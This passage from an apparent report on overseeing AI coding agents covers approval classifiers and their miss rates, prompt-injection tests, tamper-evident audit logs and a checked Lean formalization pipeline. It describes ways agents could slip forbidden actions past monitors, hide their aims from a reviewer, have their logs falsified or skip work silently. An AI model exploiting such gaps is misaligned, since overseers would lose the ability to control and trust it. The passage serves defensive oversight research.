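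The last check is weaker than the others. If the classifier finds a problem, the lead agent still receives the report, with a warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report includes a note to verify the work. By contrast, the gate for single actions fails closed, so an action without a verdict doesn't run.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the rule it broke or the reason for the block, and can look for a safer way to continue. The agent can often recover from a false alarm this way without interrupting anyone. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again.

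Some agents run with no user present. In Anthropic's original description, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This is convenient for long overnight jobs, but it gives the agent more chances to find a version of a forbidden action that the classifier will miss. With a 17% miss rate, three independent attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Attempts at the same action are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance may be much lower, but it still rises with each new variation.

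### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can normally read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't reach the network. It has to ask permission to go beyond those limits. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, the request goes to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

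Trębacz and colleagues explain the separation by the agents' different goals. Training pushes the main agent to complete the task, so it may treat approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody.

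These counts show how rarely the reviewer interrupts people, but not how many dangerous actions it approves. For that, Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denied:

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% | 3.9% |

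The second figure covers attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious. In the MonitoringBench test, the reviewer succeeded if it would have rejected at least one action in a session, which is easier than catching every bad action.

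Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions. Synthetic cases may be easier, since auto mode itself missed only 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to send out data.

The reviewers also receive different information. OpenAI's reviewer sees the main agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its private reasoning, and can run read-only checks. This gives it a better chance of learning where "abc123" came from, but also exposes it to the agent's arguments and any planted text. During testing, attackers misled it into approving some commands.

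Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without a reviewer, so these results don't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

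Auto-review stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if the organization's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar limit on its own staff, who can't individually change the sandbox requirements that administrators set.

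### Objections to automated approval

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that sell these systems. Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But Willison points out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the planted commands, and wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

In Anthropic's data from real use, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data avoid the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work. The figures also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged and on how a model graded the harm.

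Another objection is that the reviewer and the agent usually come from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. If both tend to read "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake. An operator would need to know how often a reviewer catches errors by its own developer's agents compared with other developers' agents, but neither company reports this.

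Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning.

Both companies say their gates offer no guarantees, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment, but the advice makes more sense if prompts are rare and show what the action will do. A developer who gets one such prompt a day is in a better position to judge it than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. The shop could set up Claude Code to ask a human before running any command that changes the live payment database.

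However, such a rule matches the command as written, so the agent might reach the database with a command the rule doesn't cover. Willison's response to the wider problem is to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The shop would keep the live database's password from the agent and give it a copy of the database with invented customers. The agent could still test its repair, and a mistakenly approved command could not delete anyone's payment records.

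## Audit trails that show who produced, checked and approved

GitHub can discard the operator's approval at merge time, but an auditor investigating a double charge six months later needs evidence that it did. That evidence has to come from records made at the time, which the auditor must have reason to believe.

### What each entry has to contain

To show that nobody verified their own work, a record has to link everyone involved in an artifact to the exact version that someone approved. The table lists the fields the record needs and what an auditor of the shop's repair couldn't determine without each one.

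| Field | What an auditor couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Agent, with its model and software version | Whether the producer and the verifier ran on the same model |
| Human it acted for, and who started it | Whether the verifier was the producer's own sub-agent |
| Inputs, such as the bug report and the prompt | What instructions the verifier had |
| Artifact, with the digest of its current version | Which version of the repair the colleague approved |
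| Check and its evidence | Whether anyone ran the payment tests, and what the output was |
| Verdict | Whether the check passed, failed or never finished |
| Approver | Whether the approver had also written part of the repair |
| Time | Whether the approval came before the merge |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes entries that cover most of this. Each entry records the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed, along with the sources, software and delegating agent behind the action. The approval field includes the prompt the approver saw, which is useful because people approve more unsafe requests when the prompt leaves out the context. An auditor can compare the proposed and executed actions to spot a mismatch between what somebody approved and what ran, one of the problems listed in *A Black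 Box for Agentic Processes* (2026).

### Digests

A digest, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing a single character gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. Git, the software underneath GitHub, identifies each saved version of the code by a digest.

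An approval that names a digest applies to only one version, so anyone can tell when a later edit has made the approval stale. If reviewer D approves digest 7c1e and agent B's edit then produces d402, D's approval doesn't cover the new version.

An approval sometimes needs to name a file's destination as well as its digest. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires each approval to name both the attachment's digest and the recipient, since the agent could otherwise send an approved file to the wrong person. SLSA's *Source*, part of a security framework for software supply chains, has a similar rule for code. Each approval covers only one destination, such as a particular branch of a repository, so the shop's record should name the branch too.

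### A log with three entries

A log becomes tamper-evident if each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed format for agent logs, calls this value prev_hash:

> prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(entry N − 1, in a standard layout)

The standard layout is necessary because the same fields in a different order would give a different digest.

Suppose agent A writes the shop's repair, agent B changes one line, and B then approves the result, which breaks the exclusion rule. The log would look like this, with most fields left out and invented digests of four characters:

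| Entry | prev_hash | Who | Action | Artifact | Version | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Agent A | create | repair | 7c1e | a91f |
| 2 | a91f | Agent B | edit | repair | d402 | 58be |
| 3 | 58be | Agent B | approve | repair | d402 | e37c |

The last column isn't stored in the entry, since anyone can compute it. Someone who wanted to hide the violation might change "Agent B" to "Agent C" in entry 2. The digest of entry 2 would then change, perhaps to 03d7, but entry 3 would still contain 58be, so anyone who recomputed the chain would find the mismatch.

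A forger who controls the whole log can get around this by rewriting entry 3 as well. That changes the final digest, e37c, so someone the forger doesn't control has to keep a copy of the original. The copy also protects the last entry, which has no later entry to expose a change or deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish these final digests on a public blockchain, which makes sense when two organizations can't agree on whom to trust. For audits inside one company, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

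To publish less often, they combine the digests of many entries in a Merkle tree, so that one published digest covers the whole batch. The shop could then prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying about seven other digests instead of the other 99 entries. In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different people different versions of the log, with no false alarms.

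The chain protects the evidence of B's violation, but somebody still has to find it. This database query does so:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ok.artifact, ok.who
FROM log AS ok JOIN log AS work
  ON ok.artifact = work.artifact AND ok.who = work.who
WHERE ok.action = 'approve'
  AND work.action IN ('create', 'edit')
  AND work.entry < ok.entry;
```

The query finds any approval by a party that had already worked on the same artifact. Here it matches entry 3 with entry 2 and returns "repair, Agent B". If D had approved the repair instead, it would return nothing.

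The query has to match on the artifact's name because agent A wrote only version 7c1e, and matching on version digests would let A approve d402. The log therefore needs a lasting name for each artifact and a digest for each version. A second query should find merged versions that nobody approved. The log also needs an entry whenever one agent starts another, so that the query can catch a producer's sub-agents by tracing their ancestry.

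These queries depend on log entries with separate fields. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched their structured log for delegated actions, every result was relevant. A text search of an unstructured log returned relevant results only 7.7% of the time.

### Who may write to the log

A hash chain protects an entry only after somebody has written it. If agent B kept the log, it could attribute its own edit to agent A, or leave the edit out, and the chain would still pass verification.

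In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks. In all of them, only the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools, wrote the record. They added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made the harness falsify its record as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

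Records can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar problem left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

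Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people to judge whether records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

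Checking the harness's own record against a second one worked much better. The researchers used their sandbox's log of the traffic between the harness and the model. They counted anything only in that log as an omission and anything only in the harness's record as a fabrication. On the GPT-5.5 runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

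GitHub already records the shop's pushes, approvals and merges independently of the agent, which covers much of the workflow. The agent can submit test output as evidence, but GitHub should write the entry recording who pushed or approved what. NIST's advice to assign access control and auditing to different people applies here too, since an administrator who could also edit the log could bypass the review rule and then remove the evidence.

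Some recent proposals build this separation into the log itself. In Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, the log's operator signs the entries so that the audited agent can't forge its own trail. An IETF draft from April 2026 goes further and has an independent party hold the evidence, because a company that runs agents can alter its own logs. (The IETF is the body that develops internet standards, and anyone can submit a draft to it.)

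Zhao's email example shows that a genuine log may be incomplete. The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the auditor can't decide whether the agent broke the policy.

Zhao also proves a more general result, that an audited party's own records can never establish that somebody approved every action, because the party could have left out an unapproved action without changing the rest of the records. However, one authenticated action with no matching approval is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the approval log is complete and outside the audited party's control.

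If GitHub had written the three entries above, they would therefore be enough to show that B broke the exclusion rule. To show that nobody ever broke it, the shop would need evidence that the log covers every change. The repository's history can provide that evidence for merged code, but not for a command that an agent ran directly on the payment database.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

Commands like that need a recorder between the agent and its tools. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, describes one. A wrapper captures each tool call, forwards it, waits for the result and produces a receipt:

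> R = ⟨id, tool, digest of the inputs, digest of the result, time, signature⟩

A separate service signs the receipt with its private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The receipt has no field for the agent, the human it acted for or an approver, so the shop would have to add these fields before it could run the query above.

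Small checking programs called audit agents compare the receipts with a written specification of what the audited agent may do. If an action looks wrong, the system prompts the audited agent to explain it and can block its tools. Gupta tested the design over 150 episodes with small models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| System | Time to detect a violation | Time to stop it after detection | Episodes fully reconstructed | False-alarm rate |
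|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 35.4 s | 18.9 s | 62% | 15% |
| Ordinary log monitoring | 21.8 s | 11.3 s | 73% | 12% |
| Receipts and audit agents | 11.9 s | 9.2 s | 85% | 9% |

Removing the receipts lowered the share of reconstructed episodes by 21 percentage points, while removing the audit agents lowered it by 14. This suggests that receipts help investigators trace what happened, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text reports that detection was 12.4% faster than with log monitoring, while the table implies 45%. The text also puts false alarms under 7% and the time to stop a violation at about six seconds. Gupta reports no miss rate, so how many violations the system missed is unknown.

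Gupta argues that an agent can't act undetected because every valid tool call goes through the wrapper. That is true only if the agent has no other way to act. A coding agent can write a script that makes hundreds of network requests, and the receipt might cover only the command that started the script.

### Attestations in software supply chains

Software suppliers already use signed records to show customers how they made a program. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines an attestation as authenticated, machine-readable information about an artifact. In-toto is a common attestation format. Its *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into parts that include the artifact with its digest, the type of claim, and the claim itself.

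An example attestation from SLSA (2023) records a human code review. It identifies one commit by its digest and gives the result "PASSED", the time and a link to the review. It doesn't name the reviewer, so an auditor checking the exclusion rule would have to follow the link, which may no longer work. Organizations that write their own attestations should include the reviewer and the contributors.

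SLSA's rules for building software also keep the producer from writing the record. From the second of its three build levels upward, the build platform must generate the attestation, not the customer whose code it is building. At the third level, the customer's build steps must have no access to the key that signs the attestation.

At their highest level, SLSA's rules for source code require two "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch. A trusted person must be human, so if an agent uploads the change, two humans have to review it. The shop's single approval from a colleague would therefore not be enough unless the operator also reviewed the repair. GitHub's rule, by contrast, doesn't count the operator's approval at all.

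An organization may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, if no single person can influence its identity or code. It is unclear whether a coding agent could qualify, because one person can use a prompt to change what it does without changing its code.

SLSA also requires evidence that a control stayed in force. If the shop's administrator turned off required reviews for an afternoon and merged something, the shop could no longer claim an unbroken history of review and would have to restart the claim from a later version. This makes the lapse visible, but it doesn't stop an administrator who both sets the rules and merges code.

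### Draft standards and Article 12

Agent logs don't yet have an established standard. Zhao reports that, as of late September 2026, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. An IETF working group's draft on agent identity, AIMS, specifies a minimum set of audit fields. These fields, as listed in a related IETF draft, include the agent, the party it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao points out that the fields omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. They also don't include an artifact's digest, so the shop's log could record that somebody authorized a merge without recording which version.

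Sharif's format is more detailed, but it is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. For high-risk systems, it requires one entry before an agent moves money or changes anything outside itself, and another afterwards. An entry written only after the action can't prove that a check came first. The format lets agents with little or no outside confirmation of their identity write their own entries, and recommends an independent recorder for the rest. The model's name and the digest of the output are optional, and there is no required field for the human the agent acted for. A log could therefore follow the format without containing enough information to check the exclusion rule.

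Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the article doesn't specify the fields. One exception is remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each result (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Auditors can use that log to check compliance with the Act's two-person rule for such systems. The article doesn't require a hash chain or an independent log writer.

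The delay the European Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, Articles 12 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Sharif's draft still gives the earlier date of August 2026. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

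### Wrong approvals, unread logs and private data

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered an entry since it was signed, but the decision it records can still be wrong. If the colleague approves a repair that blocks customers' genuine second orders, the approval will still have a valid signature. The entry also can't show whether the colleague read the code. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and each of those approvals could have been logged with a valid signature.

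Somebody also has to use the log. According to SLSA, its own attestations achieve nothing unless somebody inspects them. The shop could run the exclusion query automatically before each merge, making the log a permission gate, and again every night in case someone had bypassed the gate. An unread log might still deter some agents, since Sonnet 5.5 cheated much less in Ghosh's tests when told its session was recorded. But the effect might well fade if agents learned that nobody acted on the recordings.

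A log complete enough to reconstruct a decision may contain customers' names, payment details and passwords. Sharif's format stores digests of inputs and outputs instead of the data itself. Digests protect long documents better than short values, because someone can compute the digest of every likely short value and look for a match. For example, a payment under $1,000 has only 100,000 possible amounts in cents.

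Digests alone wouldn't tell an auditor why a reviewer passed the repair. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full contents of each entry with a separate key, so the shop could open three entries for an auditor and keep the rest closed. The auditor would still depend on the shop to store the contents and hand over the keys.

Privacy measures can interfere with the exclusion rule. Sharif recommends recording a human's role or pseudonym instead of a name. A pseudonym works if it always refers to the same person, but a role such as "reviewer" doesn't, because two reviewers would be indistinguishable in the query.

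Deletion causes a similar problem. EU data protection law can require a company to erase personal data, which would break a hash chain. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its digest, so that the rest of the chain can still be checked. But if a tombstone replaced entry 2 in the shop's log, the query would no longer find B's edit, so the shop should not let anyone delete entries alone. SLSA similarly recommends that removing material from a code repository's history should require an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

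Tamper protection adds little time, storage or expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For 100,000 events, that comes to roughly 51 megabytes, plus $2.30 to publish the digests. The contents take up far more space if the log includes every file the agent read and all its test output. Sharif recommends keeping high-risk systems' records for at least 12 months, twice the legal minimum that the draft cites. The shop could keep the small entries for years and delete the contents sooner. After the deletion, an auditor could still confirm who had approved the repair but could not rerun the check.

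## A complete pipeline in formal mathematics

Proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, are unusually easy to audit because the file contains every step and anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check. A small part of Lean, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Some results now depend entirely on the kernel's check. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude and announced in November 2026, is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

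The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that submits it. Somebody else still has to run the kernel, which can be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, describes one such case. Anthropic, which had produced 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, asked the post's author, an outsider, to look at them. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided.

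*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a pipeline in which agents translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF) into Lean. The DLMF is a NIST reference work with 8,833 numbered equations. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, and much of the rest of the pipeline checks that the agents are proving the right statements.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks a proof against the statement in the file, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the one the author meant. Xena gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. At least no proof of this false statement would compile. A mistake is harder to notice when the statement can still be proved. For example, an agent might restrict an equation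 to fewer numbers than the book does, or add assumptions that contradict each other, and then write a valid proof.

People make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that people wrote and reviewed, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had accepted 511 corrections by October 2026. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 statements in ProofNet, a benchmark that Mei and Douglas also use.

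Reading the statement carefully isn't always practical. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. But that reasoning fails if the assumptions contradict each other, because then anything can be proved.

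### One equation through three stages

The pipeline has three stages. At the end of each, every equation must either have the required result or appear in a file of exceptions with a reason.

| Stage | What the agents do | Required result | File of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Write each equation as a Lean theorem | A theorem with its tags | DISPOSITIONS.md |
| Verify | Check the theorem's statement against the source | A "verified" stamp | HUMAN_REVIEW.md |
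| Prove | Write the proof | A proof with no gaps | UNPROVEN.md |

Mei and Douglas use these gates because an agent left alone may get stuck on one problem or skip work without reporting it. The gates keep equations from being dropped without a record, but an equation can go on to the next stage with only an entry in the exceptions file.

Equation 5.5.3 is a convenient example. It concerns the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to almost all complex numbers:

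> Γ(z)Γ(1 − z) = π / sin(πz), where z is not an integer

In the Extract stage, a program collects the equation and its condition from the DLMF website. The equation's own markup omits the condition, so the program has to find it elsewhere on the page. An agent records which other results the equation depends on and which definitions it needs. Each definition is written only once, so that every theorem uses the same one. Another agent then writes the theorem, shown here slightly shortened:

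```
theorem complex_reflection_dlmf (s : ℂ) (_hs : ∀ m : ℤ, s ≠ m) :
  Gamma s * Gamma (1 - s) = π / sin (π * s) := by sorry
```

The second bracket is the condition that s is not an integer. "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Tags above the theorem give its DLMF number, the type of check, its place in the dependency graph, and its verification status, which starts as "unverified".

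The condition is easy to leave out because Lean can prove the equation without it. Lean defines division by zero as zero and sets the gamma function to zero where it is normally undefined, so both sides equal zero at every integer. Without the condition, the Lean theorem would also cover the integers, which the DLMF excludes.

In the Verify stage, the semantic check compares the theorem with the source in two ways. In the first, one model reads both and decides whether they match. In the second, a translator agent reads only the Lean code and its definitions, with all comments removed, and writes their meaning in plain English, which a separate judge agent compares with the DLMF. Removing the comments keeps the translator from copying what the theorem is supposed to say, much as Agent-as-a-Verifier withholds the producer's account from its contract compiler. If the theorem had lost its condition,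 the translation should begin "for any complex number", and the judge should notice the difference.

In Mei and Douglas's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro did the translation, and GPT-5.5 did both the direct comparison and the judging. A theorem gets a stamp only if both comparisons return "faithful". If either returns "diverge" or "uncertain", the model gives its reasons.

The numerical check turns the theorem into a calculation in mpmath, an established Python library, and compares the two sides at sample points. For equation 5.5.3 at z = 1/3, both sides are about 3.63. If the agent had written sin(z) instead of sin(πz), the right side would be about 9.60 and the theorem would fail the check. The check would probably miss an omitted condition, because the sample points are unlikely to include an integer. It also can't detect a theorem that covers too few numbers, since the equation still holds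 at every point tested.

A numerical failure blocks the stamp even if both models approved the theorem. If the check can't run, as with many infinite sums and limits, the theorem can still get a stamp from the semantic check alone, so this part of the pipeline doesn't fail closed. Requiring a numerical pass every time would leave many correct theorems unverified. The tag for the type of check at least shows readers what a stamp is based on.

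When a theorem fails, an agent fixes easy faults such as a wrong sign and reruns the checks. Harder cases go to the human review file. Every correction goes into an error log, which Mei and Douglas later used to build part of their test set.

In the Prove stage, agents replace "sorry" with a proof, starting with the theorems that others depend on. The pipeline freezes the theorem statements before this stage, which should stop an agent that can't find a proof from switching to an easier statement.

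### The Fresnel zeros

The vacuity check runs after the proof and looks for theorems that Lean accepts even though they establish nothing useful. It first tests whether a trivial proof method can prove the theorem. It then replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the agent's proof. If the proof still works, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other. A theorem that fails this check loses its stamp.

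Mei and Douglas developed the check because of equation 7.13.5, which concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. The function has infinitely many zeros x + iy with x and y both positive. The DLMF lists these zeros by their distance from the origin and gives an approximate formula for the nth one when n is large. The agent's Lean theorem assumed a list of all these zeros ordered by their real part, x.

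No such list can exist, because a list in increasing order of real part would have to begin with the smallest, and there is no smallest. Far from the origin, some of the zeros get closer and closer to the real axis, so y shrinks towards zero. The function is symmetric, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is one too. Swapping x and y therefore gives zeros with real parts as small as one likes. The formula followed from the impossible assumption that the list exists, as would any other formula.

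The proof compiled, and the semantic check rated the theorem faithful. Of the methods compared, only the vacuity check flagged the theorem; the others, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 as judges, accepted it. This doesn't quite count as an independent success, because the check was a response to a review of the proof that had already exposed the contradiction. When Mei and Douglas planted impossible assumptions in 20 theorems, back-translation caught all 20, so the real mistake was apparently harder to spot than the planted ones.

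The vacuity check can also miss contradictory assumptions. If the agent writes an ordinary proof that works towards the stated conclusion, the proof will break when the placeholder replaces that conclusion, and the check will not flag the assumptions.

### Auditors and the expert's override

The exception files contain both small slips and serious problems, so auditor agents review them before a human does. The auditors follow the guidelines written for human reviewers, fixing simple faults, such as a wrong convention, and adding analysis and suggestions to harder cases. Under the exclusion rule, an auditor that edits a theorem becomes one of its producers. The pipeline is consistent with this rule because the edited theorem must pass the checks again before it can get a stamp.

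A pass means less if agents can retry without limit, as it does when an agent keeps changing code until its tests pass. Limiting attempts would help, as would showing the expert how many times a theorem failed before it passed.

Only a human expert can sign off on a theorem that has failed, just as overriding a failed test in software is reserved for a human. Misprints in the source show why the pipeline needs this rule. For example, equation 20.13.5 in the DLMF gave a certain sum as θ₄, one of four related theta functions, when the correct function is θ₂. At one test point the sum is 1.5982, which matches θ₂, while the printed formula gives 0.3972.

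A theorem with θ₄ matches the source but fails the numerical check, while a theorem with θ₂ is true but fails the semantic check because it differs from the source, so somebody has to decide that the source is wrong. In the experiments, the checks flagged all seven misprinted theorems in the test set and all seven corrected versions. The DLMF's committee has since confirmed and corrected this misprint and two others.

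### Error rates and false alarms

Mei and Douglas compared their checks with several other methods on three sets of statements. One came from their own library, the Formalized Library of Mathematical Functions (FLMF), and the others were ProofNet and the graduate-level problems from *Beyond Compilation* (2026). They mainly measured the share of accepted statements that were wrong. The table compares the full set of checks with a single GPT-5.5 judge.

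| Dataset | Accepted statements that were wrong: full checks | Same: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: full checks | Same: GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The FLMF shares are high partly because 61% of the statements in that set were wrong, so the miss rate is a better guide to other settings. Calculated from the same counts, the miss rate on the FLMF set was 1.7% for the full checks and 9.7% for GPT-5.5. At these rates, if 10% of a library's statements were wrong before checking, about 0.3% of the statements accepted by the full checks would be wrong, compared with about 1.3% of those accepted by GPT-5.5.

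This accuracy came with more false alarms, and the number varied a lot. On ProofNet, the full checks caught 12 more wrong statements than GPT-5.5 and flagged 11 more correct ones, which seems worthwhile. On Beyond Compilation, they caught only seven more wrong statements and flagged 66 more correct ones. Mei and Douglas consider false alarms acceptable because auditor agents handle many of them, but they don't report how much work is left for the human expert.

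Experts reviewed the statements in Beyond Compilation that had been labelled correct but were flagged, and found 61 real defects and only 35 false alarms. That would lower the false-alarm rate from 38.4% to about 19%. The original labels came from another language model, GPT-5.2, so the 1.9% figure partly measures agreement between models. The experts would relabel as correct two of the three "wrong" statements that the full checks accepted.

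The FLMF result probably overstates how well the method works. More than half of the 289 wrong statements in FLMF were deliberate alterations, and another 76 came from errors that the numerical or vacuity check had found. On ProofNet, which is a fairer test, those two checks caught only three wrong statements beyond the 183 that the semantic check had flagged. Most of the improvement on ProofNet therefore seems to come from adding back-translation to the single judge.

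The numerical check was most useful when the source itself was wrong. One problem in Beyond Compilation states a bound on the error of a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function by adding up powers of z. With the function eᶻ and two terms of the series, the bound requires a fixed number C such that

> |z| ≤ C|z|²

for every z up to size 1. At z = 0.01, C must be at least 100, and at z = 0.001 at least 1,000, so no fixed C works. The Lean theorem was a faithful translation of this false statement, and every other method accepted it. In Mei and Douglas's own pipeline, the Prove stage would also have stopped it, since nobody can prove a false theorem from consistent assumptions. The numerical check could still save the agents from spending days looking for a proof.

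Running all the checks cost about 31 cents per statement, roughly eight times as much as the single GPT-5.5 judge. The numerical check accounted for two thirds of that cost. Giving the judge 16 statements at once was cheaper, but the share of wrong statements among those it accepted on the FLMF set rose from 15.7% to 22.2%.

### Progress and limits

Mei and Douglas formalized about a tenth of the DLMF in two person-months. The table shows the pipeline's progress on the whole reference work and on four of its 36 chapters.

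| Chapter | Equations | Stated in Lean | Verified | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error functions and Fresnel integrals | 137 | 137 | 136 | 137 |
| Gamma function | 164 | 162 | 123 | 137 |
| Theta functions | 113 | 113 | 88 | 112 |
| Hypergeometric function | 202 | 198 | 52 | 157 |
| Whole DLMF | 8,833 | 1,326 | 641 | 1,142 |

Agents have proved 86% of the theorems they stated, but only 48% have a stamp. At least 501 theorems therefore have a proof that Lean accepts but no confirmation that they match the DLMF. Counting only finished proofs would greatly overestimate how much of the library is ready to use.

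A stamp is good but not conclusive evidence. Human reviewers rejected three of 140 theorems that already had a semantic stamp and a complete proof. The checks are also not very consistent. When Mei and Douglas reran them on 40 of those theorems, the checks flagged 12, although only two were wrong. Renaming the variables, which makes no mathematical difference, raised the number of flags to 15.

Mei and Douglas warn that a theorem can pass every check while covering fewer cases than the source. The link between a Lean function and its mpmath counterpart can also be wrong. Wrong links caused four false alarms in RLM25, a set of 621 statements from research projects, and they could also hide errors. If a Lean definition is faulty but is linked to the correct mpmath function, the numerical check will test the correct function and pass a theorem about the faulty one.

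Special functions suit numerical checking because a computer can calculate their values. Fewer statements in research mathematics can be checked this way. In RLM25, the numerical check flagged only 12 statements, while the semantic check flagged 367. Experts reviewed all the flags and found 205 defects and 149 false alarms. For theorems about abstract objects, a pipeline like this would depend mostly on language models comparing texts, with the proof available only for the vacuity check.

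### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

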